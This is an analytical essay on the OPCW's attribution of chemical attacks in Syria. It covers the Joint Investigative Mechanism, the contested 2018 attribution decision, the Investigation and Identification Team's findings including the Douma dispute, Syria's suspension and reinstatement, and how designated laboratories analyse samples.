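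Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September under threat of American military action, and the OPCW supervised the destruction of the stockpile Syria declared. Reports of chlorine attacks followed within months. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so the means to carry out such attacks remained after the declared weapons were removed.

On 29 April 2014 Ahmet Üzümcü, the Turkish diplomat who led the OPCW, created the Fact-Finding Mission on his own authority and with Syria's consent. The mission was to investigate alleged attacks with toxic chemicals, "reportedly chlorine". The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council endorsed it early in 2015. By February 2019, according to Becker-Jakob, it had considered more than 80 allegations and found that toxic chemicals had certainly or very likely been used in 41 of them. It could not say who was responsible, although its evidence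 sometimes pointed to the government. For example, witnesses described helicopters dropping the chemicals, and the opposition had no helicopters.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". The JIM could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. Because the Security Council can bind states, its resolution also required Syria to give investigators access to places, people and materials.

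The JIM examined 11 cases and named a perpetrator in six. It attributed three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian government forces, and two attacks with sulfur mustard to the Islamic State. The sixth case was the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town, which killed some 80 people on 4 April 2017. The JIM reported on 26 October 2017 that the Syrian government was responsible. Its evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile.

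Russia let the Council renew the JIM's mandate in November 2016, even though two JIM reports had already blamed the forces of its ally, Syria. But it blocked attempts to act on the findings. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions for chemical attacks, and in April of that year Russia vetoed a draft that would have condemned the attack on Khan Shaykhun and required Syria to cooperate with the investigation (Talmon and Yadav, 2021, *Germany works to strengthen the international response*).

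On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due, the United States put a one-year extension of the JIM to a vote. Russia asked the Council to wait for the report, but too few members supported the request, and Russia vetoed the extension. In November, Russia proposed changing the JIM's mandate and methods. On 16 November it vetoed a Western draft that would have renewed the mandate. A rival draft that Russia backed then failed to get enough votes, and the mandate expired.

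Russia identified specific weaknesses in the JIM's report. Investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous, and they had taken no samples at the air base from which the United States said the attack had come. These criticisms of one report were fair, but they were a poor reason to close a body that still had other cases to investigate, and Russia cast its first veto before it could have read the report. A desire to protect Syria explains the vetoes better than concern about methods does, although the United States made Russia's position easier to defend by forcing a vote two days early.

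### The special session of June 2018

Two events in spring 2018 gave governments new reasons to seek another way to attribute attacks. In March someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. In April dozens of people died in an attack on Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response. Russia vetoed further attempts to restart attribution through the Security Council.

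Üzümcü openly supported giving the OPCW the power to attribute attacks. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reported that he called the lack of attribution a "major gap". As director-general, he was not neutral about widening his own secretariat's powers, but he was about to leave office and would not exercise them himself.

On 29 May eleven states asked for a special session of the Conference: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, Romania, Britain and the United States. The request needed the support of a third of the 193 members, and 65 backed it. According to a British ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), no state had obtained such a session since 2002. The 2002 session had dismissed Bustani.

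The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that there was little room for compromise. The 152 states attending could not agree even on the agenda, which passed by 98 votes to 9. Britain introduced a draft decision with 30 co-sponsors. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and all five amendments lost by more than three to one. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi. The British text passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi then withdrew its draft.

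The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis on a blog about chemical weapons, breaks down the vote by region:

| Region | Members | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Asia | 56 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 193 | 82 | 24 | 27 |

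The Swedish research institute SIPRI counts 26 abstentions, not 27. On either count, more states voted for the decision than against it in every region. But only 26 of the 108 African and Asian members voted in favour, compared with 46 of the 52 in the two European groups.

The opponents included states with no obvious interest in shielding Syria, such as Botswana, the Philippines, South Africa and India. India had voted against Kazakhstan's amendment earlier in the session. India said in its *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018) that it had come to strengthen the convention.

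As in 2002, the outcome depended on leaving abstentions out of the count. The 82 votes in favour were 77 percent of those cast but came from only 42 percent of the members. Opponents cast 24 votes and needed 42 to block the decision. Another 46 states registered at the session but voted neither way.

Russia's foreign ministry attributed the result to "direct bribery of a number of delegations and blatant blackmail". No evidence for this has emerged.

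### What the decision says about Syria and other countries

Paragraph 10, the central passage of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), says that the secretariat "shall put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting all information potentially relevant to the origin of the weapons. The mandate covers incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and on which the JIM issued no report. The Fact-Finding Mission therefore still decides whether an attack occurred, and a separate unit, the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), decides who carried it out. The secretariat reports on these investigations to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

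Relying on the JIM, the Conference also condemned Syria for four attacks and stated that the attacks showed, "by direct implication", that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons.

Two other paragraphs apply beyond Syria. Paragraph 19 affirms that the perpetrators of any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified and stresses the "added value" of an independent investigation by the secretariat. Paragraph 20 allows the director-general to provide technical experts when a member investigating an attack on its own territory asks for help identifying the culprit.

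Only the decision's paragraph on Syria orders the secretariat to investigate, but governments and the press described the decision as a step towards worldwide attribution. *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails*, a Reuters report published by The Moscow Times in November 2018, said that the team's powers would later extend to attacks anywhere. In 2025, when some governments wanted attribution in Ukraine, Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü in July 2018, said in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* that a universal mandate had been "out of the question" in June 2018 and that members would have to decide on each further country.

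Arias and Russia agree that the decision concerned only Syria. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) quotes Russia's envoy as saying this, though he also considered the decision unlawful.

### Was the decision lawful?

Supporters of the decision rely mainly on Article VIII of the convention, which covers the organization. It allows the Conference to take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention". The Conference also reviews compliance and oversees the secretariat, which must carry out the functions the Conference delegates to it. Talmon and Yadav argue that the Conference needs attribution to do its job. It can suspend the rights of a member that breaks the rules, but it can't use that power over a chemical attack without knowing who was responsible. They describe attribution as technical help, since the governing organs still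 decide whether a state has broken the treaty and what to do about it.

Supporters also cite paragraph 26 of *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification. It requires inspectors to include in their report any information they find, such as impurities in a sample, that "might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used." The JIM had used this kind of evidence when it investigated the attack at Khan Shaykhun.

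This second argument is weaker than the first. That part of the annex applies to investigations begun under Article IX, which covers challenge inspections, or Article X, which covers help for a member under attack. The Fact-Finding Mission was begun under neither. Knowing where a weapon came from also may not identify who used it, because rebels could capture an army's sarin. The paragraph does show that the drafters expected the secretariat to report evidence pointing towards a culprit, but it would not by itself justify a permanent team to name one.

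One of the Russian delegation's three objections was that only 82 of the 193 members had supported the decision. But the Conference's rules count only valid votes for or against, as they did when it dismissed Bustani. Of the other 111 members, 41 were not registered at the session. The OPCW's legal adviser confirmed that the vote was valid.

Russia's more serious claim was that attribution created new obligations for members and so required an amendment under Article XV. A single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal, so Russia would have had a veto, as it did in the UN Security Council. Ecuador, which abstained, also wanted any decision that might amount to an amendment to be made by consensus.

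The decision instructs the secretariat and does not expressly require any state to admit the new team. It does affect members indirectly. They must pay their share of the team's cost, and their existing duty under Article VII to cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions now covers one more function. But any task the Conference delegated would have the same effects. If those effects were enough to require an amendment, the clause allowing delegation would have almost no use.

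Russia also argued that attribution belongs to the Security Council, because only the Council can take coercive measures against a state. The UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, but other UN bodies had been investigating without its authorization who was responsible for abuses in Syria. The Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry had a mandate from 2011 to identify those responsible where possible, and by March 2019 it had blamed the Syrian government for 32 chemical attacks. The convention requires the OPCW's governing organs to bring grave cases to the United Nations, which implies that they can assess a case first.

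Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the fullest case against the decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He accepts that the Security Council does not inherently have the sole right to identify those responsible. His main objection concerns the balance between the OPCW's own organs. He argues that the secretariat's role under the convention is to prepare, assist and advise, that it must take doubts about compliance to the Executive Council, and that the Conference could not turn it into a body that determines responsibility. He also distinguishes verifying whether states possess chemical weapons from attributing attacks, which concerns how a state behaved in a war.

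The treaty contradicts that last point, because a whole part of its verification annex covers investigations of alleged use. His argument about the organs is better, but it would give the delegation clause little effect. The decision also has the secretariat send its reports to the Executive Council, as he says the convention requires.

Orakhelashvili is more persuasive when he calls the mandate a "blank cheque". The decision sets no standard of proof, gives the accused state no right of reply and contains no procedure for correcting a mistaken finding. He also points out that the secretariat lacks the binding right of access that the Security Council had given the JIM. These points cast doubt on the mandate's design, but they don't show that the Conference lacked the power to create it.

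The supporters have the stronger case based on the treaty's text, but no court has ruled on the question. Article XIV allows the Conference to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly agrees, but the members did not request one in 2018. The legal adviser who endorsed the vote worked for the secretariat that was gaining the power, which limited how much the endorsement could reassure opponents.

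### The budget fight

After failing to stop the June decision, Russia and its partners tried to block its funding. Arias's draft budget for 2019 included €2.4 million for the new team. Members had always adopted the budget by consensus, but in early November the Executive Council put the funding plan to a vote and approved it with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, and seven states abstained (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*).

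At the Conference later that month, Russia and China proposed an expert group, open to all members, to examine whether the new work was consistent with the convention. They said they did not want to overturn the June decision, only to settle differences about how to carry it out. A legal review was a reasonable request in itself, but Russia and China introduced the proposal on the last Friday before the meeting without consulting other delegations, and Russia was already calling the June decision illegitimate. Most states that spoke saw the proposal as an attempt to undermine that decision. The Conference rejected the proposal on 20 November by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions.

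Russia and Iran then proposed amendments that would have removed most of the team's funding, and lost those votes too. The whole budget passed by 99 votes to 27. It won more support than the June decision, probably in part because rejecting it would have endangered all the OPCW's other work. Some of the 27 also had other grievances. The Trench notes objections to the use of unspent money and to the sums set aside for international cooperation.

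Britain, Sweden and Denmark promised extra money specifically for the investigations, including £1 million from Britain. The money helped the team start work in 2019, but it also meant that governments that had campaigned for attribution were paying directly for part of it.

### The price of leaving the veto behind

China complained that the budget had been "forced to a vote" and warned that this could compromise the organization's work. A conference to review the convention followed immediately and ended without an agreed report, largely because of disputes over Syria and attribution. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, said in VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right* that the secretariat was moving into "a very political sphere", one that states had previously fought over at the Security Council.

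Supporters of the decision had to choose between a mandate that one state could end and one that many states disputed. The JIM had unanimous backing and a legal claim to Syria's cooperation, but it needed Russia's consent at every renewal. The OPCW team's mandate has no expiry date, and opponents would need two-thirds of the votes cast to abolish the team. They need only slightly more than a third to block a budget, so the team's supporters have to keep winning votes for its funding. In 2018, when 99 states voted in favour, blocking the budget would have taken 50 votes against, 23 more than opponents had.

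Becker-Jakob considers the team a step in the right direction but says that it brought "increased polarization". Talmon and Yadav think the decision was lawful, but warn that when a majority uses dormant treaty powers against the express will of a minority, it weakens treaties as a means of cooperation. But if the OPCW had waited for consensus, Russia could have prevented it from attributing any attack to Syria, its ally. The vetoes had divided the members before the OPCW voted. The vote gave Syria and Russia a lasting argument against anything the team found, because they could reject its mandate without answering its evidence.

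## What the attribution team found and who disputed it, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Syria refused a visa to the coordinator of the OPCW's new attribution team, the IIT, because the Syrian government did not recognize the decision that had created the team. The IIT could not enter the country, but it issued five reports on seven attacks, blaming Syrian government forces for six and Islamic State for one. The most serious challenge to the OPCW's work in Syria came from two of its own inspectors, who disputed how it had investigated the attack at Douma in April 2018.

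### How the team worked

When the IIT began work in June 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents, and the JIM had already named a perpetrator in six of them. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the IIT said it had ranked the other 33 by the number of casualties, the amount and apparent reliability of the evidence, and the chemical involved, and it listed nine to investigate. By 2026 it had reported on six of these; the remaining three dated from April 2014. This method favours severe and well-documented attacks, so the IIT's tally does not measure how often each side used chemical weapons.

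For its first report, the IIT received help from 16 governments and interviewed 20 people. It also used satellite images, the JIM's archives and flight data. Some of the flight data came from networks of "spotters" in opposition areas, who watched aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people of air strikes. Several human rights groups also contributed, and one, the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), describes itself as a primary source for all five reports. Many of these witnesses and groups opposed the government, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The IIT therefore had to look for support from other evidence, such as weather records and the physical remains of the weapons.

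The team considered four explanations for each attack. Aircraft could have dropped a chemical weapon, or someone could have fired one from the ground or brought one to the site and released it there. Someone could also have added chemicals to the site of a conventional attack to blame the other side. Under the treaty, a staged attack with real chemicals still counts as use, so the IIT could have named an opposition group as the perpetrator. The team also decided not to count Syria's refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt.

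Chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence from collection to analysis, was a weak point. OPCW staff had collected nothing themselves at Ltamenah, the town covered in the first report, and one bomb fragment reached them almost 11 months after the attack. The IIT reconstructed that fragment's history from videos whose locations a specialist institute had confirmed, and from witnesses' accounts of how it was collected and transferred. Video of a fragment in a crater could not establish everything that happened to it during months in storage. The IIT set aside another fragment, partly because it could not fully confirm where that one had been.

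The 2018 decision set no standard of proof, so the IIT adopted "reasonable grounds", which UN commissions of inquiry commonly use. This standard requires enough reliable information to "allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. The International Criminal Court applies a similar test before issuing an arrest warrant, but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The lower standard suits a team that can neither punish anyone nor find a state non-compliant, but it is harder to justify when governments use the team's findings to take away a member's rights.

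### Ltamenah, March 2017

Ltamenah was an opposition-held town north of Hama. In late March 2017, armed groups advanced to within five kilometres of Hama, and government forces counter-attacked. The IIT concluded that a Syrian Su-22 jet dropped a sarin bomb south of Ltamenah on 24 March and that another Su-22 did the same on 30 March. It also concluded that on 25 March a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital, which staff had moved into a cave for protection.

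The strongest evidence came from the 30 March bomb. Syria's M4000 bomb held the ingredients of sarin in two compartments separated by a membrane. Before loading it onto an aircraft, the crew used a paddle inside the bomb to pierce the membrane and mix the ingredients. Investigators had two filling plugs and part of the mixing system from the 30 March bomb. Specialists struggled to open these sealed parts and found chemicals related to sarin inside. Anyone staging the attack would have had to put the chemicals there. The bomb's fuze also appeared to have worked normally on impact, which made it less likely that someone had set off the explosion on the ground. The chemicals matched sarin made with an ingredient from Syria's stockpile.

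The physical evidence for the 24 March attack was thinner. The IIT first relied on a single fragment, probably from the nose of an M4000, and conceded that someone could have produced a similar crater on the ground. It then discovered that another fragment, handed over with the 30 March samples, had come from the 24 March crater, which shows how untidy the collection had been. The lack of publicity was better evidence against staging. The OPCW first heard of the 24 March attack while investigating the later one at Khan Shaykhun, and a group that had faked a sarin attack would presumably have publicized it.

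Syria's statements weakened its other defences. It said that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000 bombs or used them as conventional weapons, and that it had never lost control of its chemical stockpile. The claim about the stockpile would be false if opposition fighters had captured a bomb or its contents.

For the hospital attack, chemical tests supported the presence of chlorine but could not show who had released it. The IIT relied on witnesses, video, flight data and damage to the cylinder and roof, and noted that the opposition had no aircraft in the area. This evidence gives reasonable grounds for blaming the government, but it is less distinctive than the inside of a sealed bomb part.

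The IIT was less careful about who gave the orders. It stated that attacks like these happened only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it could not establish the chain of command for any of the three attacks. It also reported, without publishing the supporting information, that Syria had stored chemical weapons at Shayrat airbase in March 2017.

Member states, including Syria and its ally Russia, can read the IIT's classified annex on the sarin analysis, so they were better placed to check this part of the evidence than Iran had been with the "alleged studies" documents. Outside scientists could not check it.

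### The seven incidents

| Report | Incident | Agent | Perpetrator named | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, Su-22 jet | At least 16 |
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, helicopter | At least 30 |
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, Su-22 jet | At least 60 |
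| Second, April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit | 12 |
| Third, January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces | 43 killed, dozens more affected |
| Fourth, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | At least 11 |
| Fifth, January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces | 35 injured, dozens more affected |

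The Marea report shows the IIT was willing to blame one of the Syrian government's enemies, but it is weak evidence of impartiality because every government involved in the war was hostile to Islamic State. A finding against an armed group that Western governments supported would have been stronger evidence.

### Douma: the dispute over evidence

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, dozens of people died in an apartment building in Douma. A yellow gas cylinder lay over a hole in its roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in a building nearby. The government soon took control of the town, and OPCW inspectors first reached the site on 21 April. Unlike at Ltamenah, they could examine the scene and take their own samples. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

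Two months later a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had inspected the cylinders in Douma. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. If he was right, suspicion would fall on the opposition, which then controlled the town. The Fact-Finding Mission had instead relied on three outside experts, who worked separately and found the damage consistent with falling cylinders.

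WikiLeaks then published an email from June 2018 in which another member of the mission, whom the OPCW later called Inspector B, objected to a draft of its interim report. He thought the draft overstated the evidence for chlorine, because laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated compounds, which could have come from other sources. Leaked minutes from the same month showed that toxicologists had told the mission the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. The victims seemed to have collapsed quickly and close together, whereas people can usually smell chlorine and try to escape.

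These were serious objections, and Inspector B's helped keep the disputed claim that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders out of the interim report published in July 2018. The OPCW says the mission did most of its analysis after he left that August, so his criticism of the draft does not by itself refute the final report.

The IIT re-examined the case and reported in January 2023. It reviewed 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, and considered several ways someone could have staged the attack. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. According to the IIT, the one on the terrace burst and quickly filled the building below with chlorine at very high concentrations. This would help explain why people died before they could escape.

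The IIT's account is more convincing than the staging theory because it explains the deaths of 43 people in one building as well as the cylinders, while Henderson's assessment dealt only with how the cylinders got there. But the IIT belongs to the same secretariat whose earlier work was in question, so its agreement with that work was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted the OPCW. No panel acceptable to both sides has compared Henderson's calculations with those of the other experts.

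### Douma: the treatment of dissent

The complaints about management are stronger than those about the final conclusion. In another leaked email, a senior official told staff to take Henderson's assessment out of the OPCW's document registry and remove all traces of its delivery. Arias, the director-general, said that the assessment touched on who was responsible, which the Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to decide, and that he had advised Henderson to send it to the IIT. This was a poor reason for leaving it out of the mission's report. The report already discussed whether the cylinders had fallen from a height, and the mission could have mentioned that an inspector disagreed without naming a culprit.

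Inspector B told the journalist Jonathan Steele that in early July 2018 a senior official called some of the report's drafters to a meeting with three American officials, who insisted that the Syrian government had carried out a chlorine attack. If this happened, a government that had bombed Syria over Douma was lobbying the people writing the report. The lobbying apparently failed at the time, because the interim report published days later did not endorse the American view.

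After Henderson's assessment leaked, the OPCW hired outside investigators, who found in February 2020 that he and Inspector B had breached their duty of confidentiality. The OPCW stressed that Henderson had not been a formal member of the Fact-Finding Mission and that Inspector B had never visited the Douma sites. Arias said that the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The investigators did not assess whether the inspectors were right about the cylinders or the chemistry. The ILO tribunal that heard Bustani's case can judge whether the OPCW treats its staff lawfully, but its ruling would not settle what happened at Douma.

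Bustani took the inspectors' side. Russia held the presidency of the UN Security Council in October 2020 and invited him to speak. Britain, France, the United States and three other members voted against hearing him, and Britain argued that he had left the OPCW long before the Syrian investigations. Only Russia, China and South Africa voted in favor, and the other six members abstained. Russia's ambassador read out Bustani's statement instead, which urged Arias to listen to the inspectors.

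Britain was right that Bustani had no first-hand knowledge of Douma, and the American campaign to remove him in 2002 gave him reason to suspect pressure from Washington. But the members that blocked him from speaking failed to keep his argument or his text out of the meeting, and they made it easier for Russia to claim that the OPCW's supporters were afraid of criticism.

Conflicting drafts, an omitted assessment, an order to remove a document and testimony from staff are warning signs that the Douma finding was altered. They do not prove it, because the OPCW had technical reasons for its conclusion and the IIT reached the same one with more evidence. The documents do show that managers handled a legitimate scientific disagreement badly. The leaked objections concerned Douma, not the findings on Ltamenah or Saraqib.

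### The vote to suspend Syria

The IIT's first report led the Executive Council to adopt a decision on 9 July 2020 by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. It needed 28 votes to pass. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and ordered twice-yearly inspections of the Shayrat and Hama airbases (Masterson 2020, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*). Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, and China's head of arms control both called the decision "politically motivated".

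Arias reported in October that Syria had met none of the demands. France and 45 other states then proposed suspending some of Syria's rights. On 21 April 2021, nine days after the report on Saraqib, the Conference approved the proposal by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria lost its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold any office in the organization. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

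Syria's delegate asked governments to "reject the fabricated allegations" and to stop others from turning the OPCW into a political tool. Syria claimed that terrorist groups had staged the Saraqib attack, but according to Quinn and Masterson, it did not give the IIT the material behind that claim when the team asked for it.

The vote count also weakens the idea that the IIT served only a Western bloc. Twenty-four states voted against creating the mandate in 2018, and at least nine of them did not vote against the suspension in 2021. Still, the 87 states that voted for the suspension made up only 45 percent of the members. Opponents could have blocked the motion with 44 votes if 29 of the 34 abstaining states had joined them.

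The suspension did not persuade Bashar al-Assad's government to cooperate. Real access came only after opposition forces overthrew it in December 2024.

### What access has shown

OPCW inspectors began visiting Syria again in early 2025, and the new government let them see sites that its predecessor had never declared. Syria had listed 26 sites when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. According to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In May 2026, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them.

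Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* cites the Syrian envoy Mohamad Katoub, who reported finding more than 70 munitions, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* reported that Syrian authorities had arrested 18 suspects, including several former major generals.

In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Defence24 notes that the bombs were empty. In early November, inspectors identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

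The OPCW's Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, before the organisation had finished checking the country's old chemical weapons programme. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that Qatar drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported.

Under the stricter original terms, set out in the OPCW Conference document *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the suspension was to last until Syria had completed every measure the Council demanded in 2020. Defence24 counts 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration as still unresolved in 2026. Governments therefore rewarded Syria for cooperating rather than for completing the measures. This political judgement was defensible because the new government was admitting inspectors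 and correcting the declaration. It also shows that members can relax a technical condition when they approve of the government concerned.

The discoveries confirm the Conference's 2018 conclusion that Syria must have kept some chemical weapons. Assad's government had insisted that it had declared its whole arsenal and that only its enemies claimed otherwise. The undeclared bombs also undermine Syria's defence over Ltamenah, which depended partly on its claim to have no such bombs left in 2017. Katoub says that the munitions resemble those used in past attacks, but the discoveries do not show who dropped the bombs in any particular attack.

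The Kafr Zeita investigation tests the IIT's method more directly. The OPCW (2026) reported that the team had "full and unfettered access" to Syria, for the first time in any investigation, and received documents from the new authorities. The investigators still concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinder, and they found no concrete support for the former government's denials.

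The new government isn't a neutral source, however. Syria's interim president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, led Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, one of the groups fighting around Ltamenah in March 2017. Assad's government had accused such groups of staging chemical attacks. Al-Sharaa's officials have an interest in handing over files that incriminate Assad and withholding any that would embarrass their own side. It is harder for inspectors to identify missing documents than to verify a bomb.

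The discoveries provide almost no evidence about Douma. Chlorine cylinders are ordinary industrial goods, so neither a government attack nor one staged by the opposition would have required a secret stock of chemical bombs. Flight logs or military orders from 7 April 2018 could help settle who was responsible, but the evidence on whether the OPCW's managers treated the dissenting inspectors fairly is in the organization's own files in The Hague.

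## Whose laboratories analyse the samples, 1996 to 2026

Inspectors can now enter sites in Syria, but they still depend on other governments to test the samples they collect there. The OPCW (2026) reported that its teams took 15 samples from three undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. An earlier sample from one of these locations had contained a chemical warfare agent, so the inspectors took four more there for designated laboratories to analyse. Those laboratories are in member states, and most do defence work. The IAEA also sends most of its environmental samples to members' laboratories. A government could therefore try to influence a finding after an inspection by having its chemists report a substance that isn't in a sample or omit one that is.

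### From the site to two laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification sets out the main steps for handling samples, and the OPCW's procedures add the details. Inspectors seal each sample and record everyone who handles it. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. The samples go first to the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague, where chemists check the seals and split each sample into portions.

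They send the portions out under code numbers, together with controls that look the same. Some controls are blanks, which are the same sort of material (soil, for example) with nothing added, and others are spiked with a known chemical. A laboratory that reports a chemical in a blank has probably contaminated its equipment or misread its data. One that misses a spike might also miss a similar chemical in the real sample.

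The director-general chooses the laboratories, and the annex requires at least two for any sample that leaves the site. They work separately, and the OPCW keeps their identities confidential. The secretariat compares their results with each other and with its own list of controls, then writes the report. If both laboratories find the same chemical, a mistake by one of them can't explain the match. The annex does not say what happens if they disagree, but the laboratories must return any unused sample, which makes a third analysis possible.

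### Earning and losing designation

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out how a laboratory qualifies. The laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests. Its three most recent marks must be three As, or two As and a B. Laboratories that test blood and urine must pass a separate series of tests.

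In a proficiency test, the laboratory must identify chemicals in the samples it receives. Atas describes two sets of vials in slides on the website of Turkey's disaster agency, each set containing a sample, a blank and a control. The laboratory has 15 days to report, and a single false positive means failure. A designated laboratory must normally take a test every year. If it does badly, the director-general may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and either way it receives no more real samples.

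In March 2026 the network had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended. The OPCW did not name them, but only four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, have recent marks below the required standard.

| Location | Designated laboratories | Marks below standard |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 14 | 2 |
| Australia, Japan, South Korea | 4 | 1 |
| Russia, China, Iran | 5 | 0 |
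| Brazil, India, Pakistan, Singapore, Switzerland | 6 | 1 |

Africa and the Arab countries have none of these laboratories, and Latin America has only Brazil's. Any country can apply, but it needs expensive instruments and staff who can repeat the test year after year.

Members' laboratories also help to run the tests. A French laboratory helped prepare the samples for the tenth test for blood and urine laboratories, and a Dutch one helped evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). Dstl, the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, describes in *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* how it helped design and prepare samples for an environmental test. Whoever prepares the samples knows what is in them and could tell a friendly laboratory. Participants do see a draft evaluation, which they can discuss with the secretariat and comment on for two weeks.

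The marks show no sign of favouritism towards the West. Three of the four laboratories below the standard belong to allies of the United States, while the Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories received only As in the six tests from 2023 to 2025. But a proficiency test measures only skill, so a laboratory could get every answer right and still lie about a real sample.

### Cotton swipes at the IAEA

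The IAEA's swipe sampling began after the 1991 Gulf War when, by the agency's account, inspectors wiped objects from a destroyed nuclear facility with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The agency officially adopted the method in 1996, according to the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025). Inspectors now use cotton squares ten centimetres wide and send them to the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where staff screen the samples and code them to hide their country of origin. Most samples then go to the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of outside laboratories that the agency has certified.

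Laboratories examine the swipes in two ways. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium or plutonium on a swipe together. Particle analysis measures single grains, so it can find one highly enriched grain that bulk analysis would average in with thousands of ordinary ones. The most powerful tool for particle analysis is a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer, which fires a beam of ions at a grain and sorts by mass the atoms it knocks loose.

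The IAEA depended on members for its most sensitive particle work until 2011, when it installed its own instrument at Seibersdorf. Few laboratories owned one at the time. The agency later added a new spectrometer for bulk analysis, described in *Validation of Neptune Plus MC-ICP-MS for Bulk Analysis of Environmental Swipe Samples* (2014). With its own machines, the agency can recheck a surprising result without asking a government for help, but it still needs members for most of the work. The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* reports that 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of the more than 470 samples that inspectors collected in 2021.

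Most of the outside laboratories belong to governments or public institutes. Microscopy Australia says its facility at the University of Western Australia, which joined in 2012, is the only university laboratory qualified for this work. The European Commission also has a laboratory, with its own large-geometry instrument.

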